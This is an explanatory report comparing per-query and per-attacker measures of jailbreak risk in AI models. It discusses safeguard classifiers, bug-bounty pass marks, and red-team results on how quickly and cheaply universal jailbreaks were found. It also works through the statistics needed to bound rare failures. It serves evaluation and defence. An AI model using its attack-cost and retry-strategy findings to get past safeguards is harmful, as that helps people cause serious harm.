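# Per-query and per-attacker measures of jailbreak risk

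## What the two measures count

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, which developers build to stop the model from helping people do serious harm. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs some measure of how often, or how badly, those safeguards fail. The per-query rate is the number of harmful outputs per million queries. The per-attacker probability is the chance that one determined person finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to help across a whole dangerous domain, such as making biological weapons. Because the first measure counts outputs and the second counts people who succeed, one can rise while the other falls.

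### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers usually stack several safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for an imaginary developer. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down requests that could help with large-scale harm. Safeguard classifiers are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous; one checks each request before it reaches the assistant, and another checks the request and the answer together. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then an account ban, and in serious cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under a new name. The developer also buys jailbreaks from the people who find them and retrains its models against them every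 24 hours. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this kind of layering "defence-in-depth". It limits the damage when any one safeguard fails.

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attacks by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), contrasts a one-off toxic remark with a universal jailbreak, a method that works like a recipe and keeps producing accurate, harmful information. Some kinds of request are also much easier to unlock than others. Davies thinks this explains some of the public confusion about how safe models are, because a developer's documents can correctly describe a model as very robust even though people soon post examples of it being offensive.

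### Harmful outputs per million queries

The per-query rate is a simple fraction:

*per-query rate = harmful outputs in a period ÷ queries in the same period*

The period for the per-query measure might be a day or a month, and people usually multiply the result by a million to make it easier to read. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) states that the expected number of failures equals the number of queries times the probability of failure on each. A developer that knows both can forecast the number of incidents.

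The numerator depends on what counts as a failure. The same paper tries three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful outputs, the next adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish. One of its models, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while another, Gemma, produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. Changing the definition therefore changes the two models' expected incidents by quite different amounts.

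The denominator causes more trouble, because three different populations of queries go by the same name.

A rate over all traffic is a share of everything that users send, nearly all of it harmless. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate such a rate before a model's release. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the replacement shows one of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives the results per 100,000 turns. GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search 35.2 times per 100,000 turns.

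Even "all traffic" is incomplete. Williams and colleagues leave out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and everything sent through the developer API. They also include only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime has some reason to avoid being in that sample.

A tester can collect only requests that a model ought to refuse and count how many it answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with 313 harmful queries and no jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on a single try. When the experimenters drew 10,000 answers to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer, though the share of all answers that were harmful was much smaller. Neither figure is a rate over ordinary traffic, because that rate would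 also depend on how often real users send such requests.

**Red-team attempts.** A red teamer is a person paid or otherwise rewarded to attack a system so that the developer can measure and fix its weaknesses. Nearly every query in the denominator is therefore an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports between 0.005 and 0.019 "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand red-team queries, or roughly 5 to 19 per million, for four versions of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. The numerator counts working methods of attack, each of which could produce any number of harmful outputs, so the figure is easy to misread as a per-query rate of harmful outputs.

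The same paper reports that the newest version refuses 0.05% of production queries. This figure covers ordinary traffic, but it counts refusals, so it mostly measures inconvenience to legitimate users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), on which these systems build, also uses two denominators. Its classifiers cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

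Suppose an assistant receives a million queries, of which 100 are harmful requests, and 10 of those 100 use a jailbreak. The assistant refuses all 90 plain requests and answers 5 of the 10 jailbreaks. Those five answers are 5 per million of all queries, 5% of harmful requests and 50% of jailbreaks. All three rates are correct, but only the first can be multiplied by total traffic. Applying the 50% rate to a million queries would give half a million harmful answers instead of five. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) invites this mistake when it applies a success rate from automated attacks to a service with "millions of interactions per day".

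### The chance that an attacker finds a universal jailbreak

The per-attacker probability has people in the denominator:

*per-attacker probability = actors of a stated kind who find a universal jailbreak within a time budget ÷ all actors of that kind who try*

The per-attacker measure gives each actor a fixed amount of time, such as a number of hours or weeks, and does not count queries. A related figure, the any-attacker probability, is the chance that at least one actor in a stated population succeeds. If each of 100 actors independently has a 1% chance of success, this probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, attackers also share what they find, so one success can help many people.

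Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on "the vast majority of queries" in one domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. They base this definition on three conditions that they think an AI model must meet before it gives a non-expert significant uplift, meaning that access to the model increases that person's chance of causing harm.

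A jailbreak in effect turns a guarded model into one with no safeguards if it meets three conditions. The first is reliability, because a non-expert usually cannot check a scientific claim, and an answer that may be wrong is of limited use. The second is breadth, because a complex technical process has many steps, and the model has to help with the vast majority of the questions on which the person would otherwise get stuck. The third is detail, because general textbook knowledge does not tell anyone how to carry out a procedure.

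Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary. Cunningham and colleagues restate the definition with "a majority" of queries in place of "the vast majority". AISI describes techniques that work across a range of categories of harmful request, which is different from covering one domain thoroughly. Clymer and colleagues use the strictest definition of these, an automatic or trivially easy procedure that takes any question and gets the same response that unrestricted access would give.

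Testers have to turn the definition into a pass mark, and some pass marks come from contests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) has since made the contest a standing private programme and doubled the reward. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) instead use a percentage, applied to a large set of requests covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

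| Source | Test questions | Pass mark for "universal" |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 10 | All ten, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 8 | All eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 contest | 10 | All ten, with one prompt in a fresh chat, without setting off moderation |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 contest | 5 | All five, on the same terms |
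| Timm and colleagues | 72 in each of five domains | More than 75% in at least one domain |

The choice of pass mark can determine whether a trial finds any successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the eight questions. Against an older version of the classifiers, red teamers found 13 such attacks, but only four answered all eight questions. Against a later version they found five, and none answered all eight. OpenAI's GPT-5 contest also had a $10,000 prize for answering all ten questions with several different prompts. This is easier than answering them all with one prompt, but a weapon-maker probably wouldn't care how many prompts it took.

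The attacker's skill matters at least as much. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a stock of mostly public techniques, and had one experienced red teamer assemble another 500 from the same stock. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. These are shares of attacks, so they are not per-attacker probabilities, but they do show that a figure for "an attacker" is close to useless without a description of the attacker. Clymer and colleagues specify a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

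Whether an attacker succeeds can depend entirely on the time budget. Davies reports that AISI's team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another that came out six months later. The team would therefore break only the first model if given an hour, but both if given a full day. The time needed also varies by domain. On a single model, the team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and these times come from a practised team rather than the novices Clymer and colleagues have in mind. The budget can also be set in money. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

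Results also depend on the attackers' tools, so finding no jailbreaks with one set of tools is no evidence that another set would find none. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they used only fixed prompts and left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the contest, using automated tools and a good deal of effort, broke the version of their classifiers that had no complete jailbreak in the contest.

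Clymer and colleagues measure evasion cost, the time an actor must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of requests answered, instead of setting a single pass mark. Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent. During the main test, the developer adds the time a red teamer would have lost to a ban to their hours, instead of actually banning them. Anyone who needs a probability can get one from these curves by choosing a number of requests and a number of hours.

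### Two assistants compared

Two hypothetical assistants each receive a billion queries a day. The first gives 1,000 dangerous answers to unrelated users. One user learns something about handling a toxin, another something about an explosive, and none of them can use the same method to get their next question answered. The first assistant's per-query rate is 1,000 divided by a billion, or 1 per million.

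The second assistant gives 200 dangerous answers, all to one person who has found a universal jailbreak. This person can base each question on the previous answer and, when a step fails, describe what happened and ask what to change. The rate is 0.2 per million, a fifth of the first assistant's, but the second assistant is far more useful to someone building a weapon.

The second assistant still looks five times safer when the denominator includes only harmful requests. If both assistants receive 10,000 harmful requests a day, the rates are 10% and 2%. The ranking reverses when risk is measured per attacker. If ten equally skilled people with the same tools spend two weeks attacking each assistant, and none finds a universal jailbreak in the first but one does in the second, the per-attacker rates are 0 in 10 and 1 in 10.

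If each assistant received another billion queries a day, all about recipes and homework, the per-query rates would fall by half, to 0.5 and 0.1 per million, with no change to the safeguards. The person with the universal jailbreak would still get 200 answers, and the result for the ten attackers would still be 1 in 10. Similarly, if an assistant lost half its harmless traffic, its per-query rate would almost double. Reporting the raw number of dangerous answers would remove this dilution, but 1,000 would still look worse than 200.

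The per-query rate is right about the first assistant for harms that need only one answer, such as encouraging a person in crisis to hurt themselves. For those harms, 1,000 failures a day are worse than 200. Both rates are hard to observe, however. OpenAI says that its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages (5 per million), so both assistants' failure rates would be too low for it to detect. Trials with human attackers require expert time and prize money. The remaining questions are which measure should govern decisions about catastrophic misuse and what resources each takes to estimate.

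## How many tests each measure needs

A developer needs about three million test queries with no harmful outputs to claim that such outputs are rarer than 1 per million queries. It needs 299 attackers who all fail to find a universal jailbreak to claim that fewer than 1% of attackers find one. Both numbers come from the same formula, which statisticians used for drugs and machine parts long before language models. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which is often false for queries and sometimes false for attackers.

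### The bound from a clean run

Suppose that every test has the same probability *p* of failing and that no test affects another. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If the true failure rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the tests would have been above 95%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for planning small clinical trials. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment with the drug and none loses any hearing, the investigators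 can be 90% confident that the treatment brings the rate below 31%, but six patients would be too few.

For large *n*, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, gives this "Rule of Three" and suggests using it for about 100 tests or more. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1 per million gives the three million clean queries.

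At 95% confidence, a tester who always sets bounds this way will set them too low at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that one particular system has a 95% chance of being below its bound. Scholz points out that this is awkward for very rare events, because the tester adds a 5% risk of being wrong about the bound to a far smaller risk. Raising the confidence to 99% helps, but it takes 4.6 million clean queries instead of 3.0 million.

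When some tests fail, the tester can use the 1934 Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a sample of 20 items with four defects. The observed rate is 20%, but the upper end of the interval is 40%. To show that the per-query rate is at most 1 per million, the tester needs 4.7 million queries if one of them fails and 6.3 million if two do.

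A system that meets the target can easily fail the three-million-query test. If its true rate is 0.5 per million, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. Even at 0.1 per million, the chance is 74%. A developer that expects its system to be only slightly better than the target should therefore plan a larger test that allows several failures.

A tester should also fix the size of the test beforehand. Suppose the tester plans three million queries, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.7 million in the hope of seeing no more. A system with a failure rate of exactly one per million queries then has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%. If the tester is willing to extend the test again to 6.3 million after a second failure, the chance rises to about 9.4%.

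Most published tests are far smaller than this. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) put Clopper-Pearson intervals on the chance that a model gives catastrophic help somewhere in a conversation. They sampled 50 sequences of questions for each scenario and type of attack. Their lowest interval, for Amazon's Nova Premier on cybercrime, ran from 0 to 7.1% (71,000 per million), which is the two-sided interval for 50 samples with no catastrophic responses. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a test with no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, leaves an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would show no failures on that test 59% of the time.

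Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that is feasible for a benchmark. Three million is 30 times that. A large developer could perhaps afford the queries, but it would also have to grade the answers. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 300 in three million, and people would have to check each one. A grader that misses half of the harmful answers doubles the true bound, because only half of the failures are counted.

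Aviation engineers often have to show a risk of one in a billion, which Scholz calls "difficult if not impossible" to establish directly from flight data. They avoid needing such large samples by multiplying larger risks that they can verify and building in redundancy, such as a second engine. Similarly, an AI developer could show that refusal training and a safeguard classifier each miss at most one harmful request in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 tests each with no misses, and then claim that the pair misses at most one in a million. This works only if the two fail independently, which is harder to assume for safeguards than for engines because an attacker looks for a prompt that gets past both.

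The bound also applies only to the population the tester sampled. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur notes that real attackers' queries may be closer to the benchmarks, but there is no large public collection of them to compare. Without reason to think that the model fails at similar rates on test queries and real ones, three million test queries without a failure do not bound the failure rate in real use.

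### Attackers as the unit

The same formula applies to the per-attacker probability, with attackers counted instead of queries. If 299 attackers each get the full time budget and none finds a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the per-attacker probability is 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires testing 2,995 attackers with no successes.

These numbers are small next to three million, but each test takes much more work. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. If every attacker spends two weeks, 299 attackers need about 11.5 person-years and 2,995 need about 115. The testers must also resemble the attackers the developer is worried about, and it is hard to hire 299 people who have a biology degree and are good at jailbreaking.

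Small trials leave very wide bounds. Ten people attacked each of the two hypothetical assistants. None succeeded against the first, and one succeeded against the second. The upper bounds on the probability of success are 26% for the first and 39% for the second. Because one success in ten is also compatible with a true probability as low as 0.5%, this trial cannot show which assistant is harder to break.

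An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after reading the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without knowing what the first person learned. Red teamers who share a chat channel are therefore more like one large attacker than several separate ones. Kaur considers counting each prompt as a trial, which inflates the sample size, the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the formula in its own favour.

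Kaur argues that much smaller trials can be enough for an easier question, such as whether a system is weak or strong. Suppose that a type of red-team campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine, because such campaigns fail against 10% of weak systems and 90% of strong ones. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 prompts to get as much evidence for distinguishing a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate.

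But if the campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, even five failed campaigns in a row lower the odds that the system is weak by less than a factor of eight. To know which case applies, the developer has to try the same red teamers on a system it knows is weak and on one it has good reason to think is strong. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the results of such a check. Without one, a red team may find nothing because it is poor at finding jailbreaks. The smaller trial can only sort a system into one of two classes. It can't show that the per-attacker probability is below 1%, because in Kaur's example even the strong systems break 10% of the time.

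### At least one success among many attackers

A developer with a public product faces many attackers at once. If *N* actors try independently, and each has probability *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The any-attacker probability is the remainder:

*any-attacker probability = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If each of 1,000 actors has a 1% chance of success, at least one is almost certain to succeed. If each has a 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is still 63%. So a developer could spend 115 person-years testing with 2,995 attackers, see all of them fail, and still be unable to rule out a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will succeed.

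To keep the any-attacker probability at or below 5% for 1,000 real attackers, *p* has to be about 5 in 100,000. Showing that takes about 58,000 unsuccessful test attackers, or well over 2,000 person-years at two weeks each. A developer needs about 58 test attackers for every real one, and this ratio hardly changes with the size of the population, so even ten real attackers would require more than 580. For a worldwide product, nobody knows *N*, the number of real attackers.

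| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests if none fails | If one fails | If two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-query rate below 1 per million | 3.0 million queries | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| Per-attacker probability below 1% | 299 attackers | 473 | 628 |
| Per-attacker probability below 0.1% | 2,995 attackers | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| Any-attacker probability at most 5%, for 1,000 independent actors | about 58,000 attackers | about 92,000 | about 123,000 |

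In the table, a "failure" in the attacker rows means that the safeguards failed, because a test attacker found a universal jailbreak.

A single success matters far more when attackers share their discoveries. Suppose there are 1,000 actors with a per-attacker probability of 0.1%. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, one actor on average ends up with a universal jailbreak. If they publish everything, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds a universal jailbreak, and all 1,000 then have it. With no change in the actors' skill, sharing raises the expected number of people with a working method from one to about 630.

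Sharing also changes who belongs in *N*. A hobbyist who breaks models for fun and posts the results doesn't want to make a weapon, but someone who does can read the post. *N* should therefore include everyone whose discoveries might spread, presumably a much larger group than would-be terrorists. But the developer can also read the post and start on a fix.

Clymer and colleagues account for sharing by simulating what would happen if a universal jailbreak became public on a given day. In the simulation, misuse attempts begin at random times over a period. Until the jailbreak is released, each attempt's chance of success follows a curve for a model with working safeguards. On the day of release, every attempt under way switches to the curve for a model without safeguards. The simulation preserves each attempt's progress by converting it into the time an attacker with an unguarded model would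 have needed to get equally far. Attempts that begin later follow the unguarded curve from the start.

### Hours instead of people

Testers often know how many hours their red teamers worked, and there is a version of the bound for hours. Suppose that attackers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of working *T* hours without a discovery is then e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

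*λ = 3/T per hour*

After 3,000 hours without success, the upper bound on the discovery rate is one per 1,000 hours. An attacker who spends 80 hours, or two working weeks, would then have at most a 7.7% chance of success. Lowering that limit below 1% takes about 23,800 unsuccessful hours, close to the total for 299 people working 80 hours each.

The amount of work is the same, but a tester can now get the hours from ten people working for more than a year. This is equivalent only if the discovery rate is constant, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is.

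Because people differ in skill, extra hours from the same people are a poor substitute for extra people. If 5% of attackers would always find a universal jailbreak within 80 hours and the other 95% never would, a group of ten has a 60% chance of including no one who would succeed. In that case, the tester would record 23,800 hours without a universal jailbreak and report an upper bound of 1%, when the true per-attacker probability is 5%. With 299 different people, the chance of including no one who would succeed is practically zero.

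The rate can also change as people work. An attacker who learns how a classifier reacts may be more productive in the second week than in the first, so a trial of one-day attempts would give too low a bound for longer ones. Or the attacker may run out of ideas. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this second possibility for a defender, whose chance of finding and repairing a weakness can fall from round to round. Repair is still certain eventually if the sum of the chances over all rounds is infinite. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a weakness has only a 1% chance of surviving 99 rounds. If they fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all weaknesses are never found. A red team in that position can keep adding hours without a success to *T*, which lowers its bound, without learning anything about what a fresh attacker would find.

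New tools can raise the rate suddenly. If an automated attack program appears in June, the hours of manual work done in May have little bearing on attacks in July.

One remedy is to report the whole curve instead of assuming a constant rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of how AI agents assist with illegal tasks over several turns and in several languages, does this using the number of strategies tried instead of hours. Its discovery curve shows the probability that at least one strategy has worked after a given number have been tried. The area under the curve, up to a fixed maximum number of strategies, is a single score that is higher when jailbreaks come earlier. The score distinguishes between models that attackers break equally often in the end but at different speeds. The curve covers only the range tested, so estimating the risk from longer attacks still requires extrapolation.

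The hours may also be uncertain. Sharma and colleagues had to estimate them from server logs and a survey in which red teamers may have overstated their time. Overstating *T* makes the bound too low.

Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack. When none of the attacks in a test is universal, they calculate the cost as though three had been, and report the result as the least an attacker would spend on average, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 failed attacks, this is roughly the price of trying 334. A lucky attacker would pay less. The estimate also assumes that the attacker draws at random from the same stock of attacks, which a skilled attacker would not do.

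### Why three million queries may count as far fewer

When developers measure the per-query rate on real traffic, queries from the same account tend to have the same result. Someone who has found a jailbreak that works will use it again. A user who only wants help with homework may send thousands of queries that could never have produced a jailbreak, and the last thousand add almost no information beyond the first thousand.

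Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r*

Here *m* is the number of queries per account and *r* is the correlation between queries from the same account. The correlation is 0 if those queries are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always pass or fail together. The effective sample size is the number of queries divided by the design effect. If three million queries come from 1,000 accounts, *m* is 3,000. With a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 31 and the effective sample size is about 97,000.

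More queries from the same accounts would barely help. With 1,000 accounts and a correlation of 0.01, the effective sample can never exceed 100,000, however many queries each account sends. Spreading the queries over more accounts would help, because at ten queries per account the design effect is only 1.09. About 3.3 million queries from 330,000 accounts would then be as informative as three million independent ones.

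Putting 97,000 into the rule of three gives a bound of about 31 per million. Kaur warns against treating this as exact, because the design effect only approximates how much an estimate varies, while the Clopper-Pearson method needs a real count of independent tests. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each account its own failure rate. For the same 1,000 accounts and the same correlation, this gives a bound of about 9 per million. The bounds differ by more than a factor of three, but under both methods, three million clean queries fall well short of showing a rate below 1 per million. Under the beta-binomial model, a system that failed exactly once per million queries would pass this test about 71% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if queries were independent.

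Sampling the same prompt repeatedly creates the same problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four for which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with such a response. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were bad, which suggests that responses to the same prompt were strongly correlated.

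Correlation may be the best argument for testing with people. If nearly all the harmful outputs come from a few accounts whose owners have found a method, the number of such accounts matters more than the number of queries they send. The per-attacker probability measures this directly.

### Turning a per-query rate into a per-attacker probability

There is a simple way to convert one measure into the other, and it works in a narrow set of cases. If an attacker sends the same query *k* times, and each attempt has probability *p* of producing the harmful output, then:

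*probability of at least one harmful output = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

In this formula, *p* is the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed query produces the harmful output on any one sample. If *p* is one in 10,000, an attacker who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of success, and one who tries 30,000 times has a 95% chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the same formula to a service with a million queries a day and a failure probability of one in a million. The paper correctly gives an average of one harmful output a day, but it also gives the probability of at least one as roughly 1. The correct probability is 63%, and the paper's approximation is accurate only when the result is well below 1.

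The conversion greatly understates an attacker's chance of success if *p* is a rate over all traffic. In the earlier example, an assistant gave harmful answers to 5 queries per million overall and to 50% of jailbreaks. Over ten retries, the first rate gives an attacker a 0.005% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and the second gives a 99.9% chance. The attacker is sending jailbreaks, so the second figure is much closer to the truth.

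Even among harmful queries, an average can mislead, because some are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer. In the experiment with 313 harmful queries, Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of them on a single try. After 10,000 tries per query, it had given a harmful answer to 17.9%. It would have done so for all of them if every query had a 0.3% chance on each try. The share after 10,000 tries was 27.1% for Phi-4 and 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, so the mix of easy and hard queries varies widely between models.

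The average failure rate overstates the danger for a query picked at random and can understate it for an attacker who can choose the query. Suppose 99 queries in 100 never fail and the hundredth fails 1% of the time. The average failure rate is then one in 10,000, which implies a 63% chance of success in 10,000 tries. For a query picked at random, the real chance is 1%. But an attacker who knows the weak query needs about 100 tries.

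Attackers also reword their queries, and *Estimating Tail Risks* finds that even innocent rewording can change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. When a person rewords a prompt after each refusal, usually hoping to raise *p*, it changes with every attempt, so no single value describes the attack. The formula also fails if the model always gives its most likely answer, since retrying then produces the same text, and it leaves out account bans. If a developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, 10,000 retries need 500 accounts.

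The biggest gap is between getting one harmful output and having a universal jailbreak. Suppose a project needs answers to ten separate questions, each with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. An attacker who only retries needs about 100,000 attempts on average, and must also recognise the right answer to each question, which a novice usually can't do. With a universal jailbreak, ten or twenty attempts might be enough. Retrying is therefore a fair model of someone who wants one specific output and can recognise it, such as working malicious code, but a poor model of someone who wants a guide through a long technical process.

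### One success against any number of failures

One verified universal jailbreak is enough to show that a system can be broken, but no number of unsuccessful attackers can prove that it is unbreakable. If *n* attackers all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which gets smaller as *n* grows but never reaches zero.

Medicine has the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers who combine the results of many trials, warns that finding no cases does not show that a drug is harmless, and tells them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that no one saw in a trial. This errs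 on the side of caution, because it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

Kaur expresses the asymmetry in terms of odds. If the checks on reported jailbreaks wrongly confirm 1% of false reports, a confirmed jailbreak multiplies by 100 the odds that the system can be broken. A clean result barely changes those odds, however large the test, because a breakable system that fails very rarely would probably have passed too. Reports need checking because models sometimes answer dangerous questions with confident nonsense.

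The asymmetry applies to whether a system can be broken at all. A clean run can be stronger evidence than a failure about how often the system fails. Kaur calculates that, for deciding between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. One failure in 520 also favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

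A single success leaves the per-attacker probability very uncertain. If one of 299 attackers finds a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound is about 1.6%, and the true figure could be less than 0.02%. The developer can't repair the weakness and then count the trial as 299 failures, because the repair blocks only the method that attacker found. The developer would need new attackers to learn how many other methods remain.

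## Experiments that sample model outputs repeatedly

Few testers can send three million queries and grade the answers, so several research groups have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur from much smaller samples. Most estimate each query's elicitation probability instead of checking once whether the model refuses it. A single test can't distinguish a query the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 from one it always refuses.

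### Forecasts from the riskiest test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred test queries to forecast three quantities for a deployment that receives *n* queries, where *n* can be many thousands.

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries, which is roughly the strength of the best jailbreak in the batch. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output if the model answers every query once:

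*aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

If all the queries had the same elicitation probability, this would be the formula for retrying a single query.

The forecasts use extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, and proceed as follows:

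1. Draw a set of test queries and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, work out the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability.

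Along the line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by the same amount, and so multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction. Suppose a tester has measured only two points, an elicitation probability of 0.0001 for the top 1-in-100 query and 0.001 for the top 1-in-1,000 query. In base-10 logarithms, −log *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by three quarters.

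| Query | −log₁₀ *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |
| Top 1 in a million (forecast) | 1.27 | 5% |

The probability rises tenfold at the first step and less than threefold at the last. Multiplying by ten at every step would have given 100% for the top 1-in-a-million query.

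For a deployment of a million queries, the worst-query risk in this example is therefore about 5%. With a threshold of 1%, the behaviour frequency is about 1 in 26,000, or 39 queries in the million. The aggregate risk is over 99%, because the riskiest 10,000 queries would produce about five harmful outputs. Almost nine-tenths of those would come from queries that produce one less than 1% of the time, so blocking the few worst queries would barely reduce the total. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very risky.

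Small errors in the measured points can greatly change the forecast. If the measured value for the top 1-in-1,000 query had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for a million queries would be 15%, and if it had been 0.0005, the forecast would be 1.4%.

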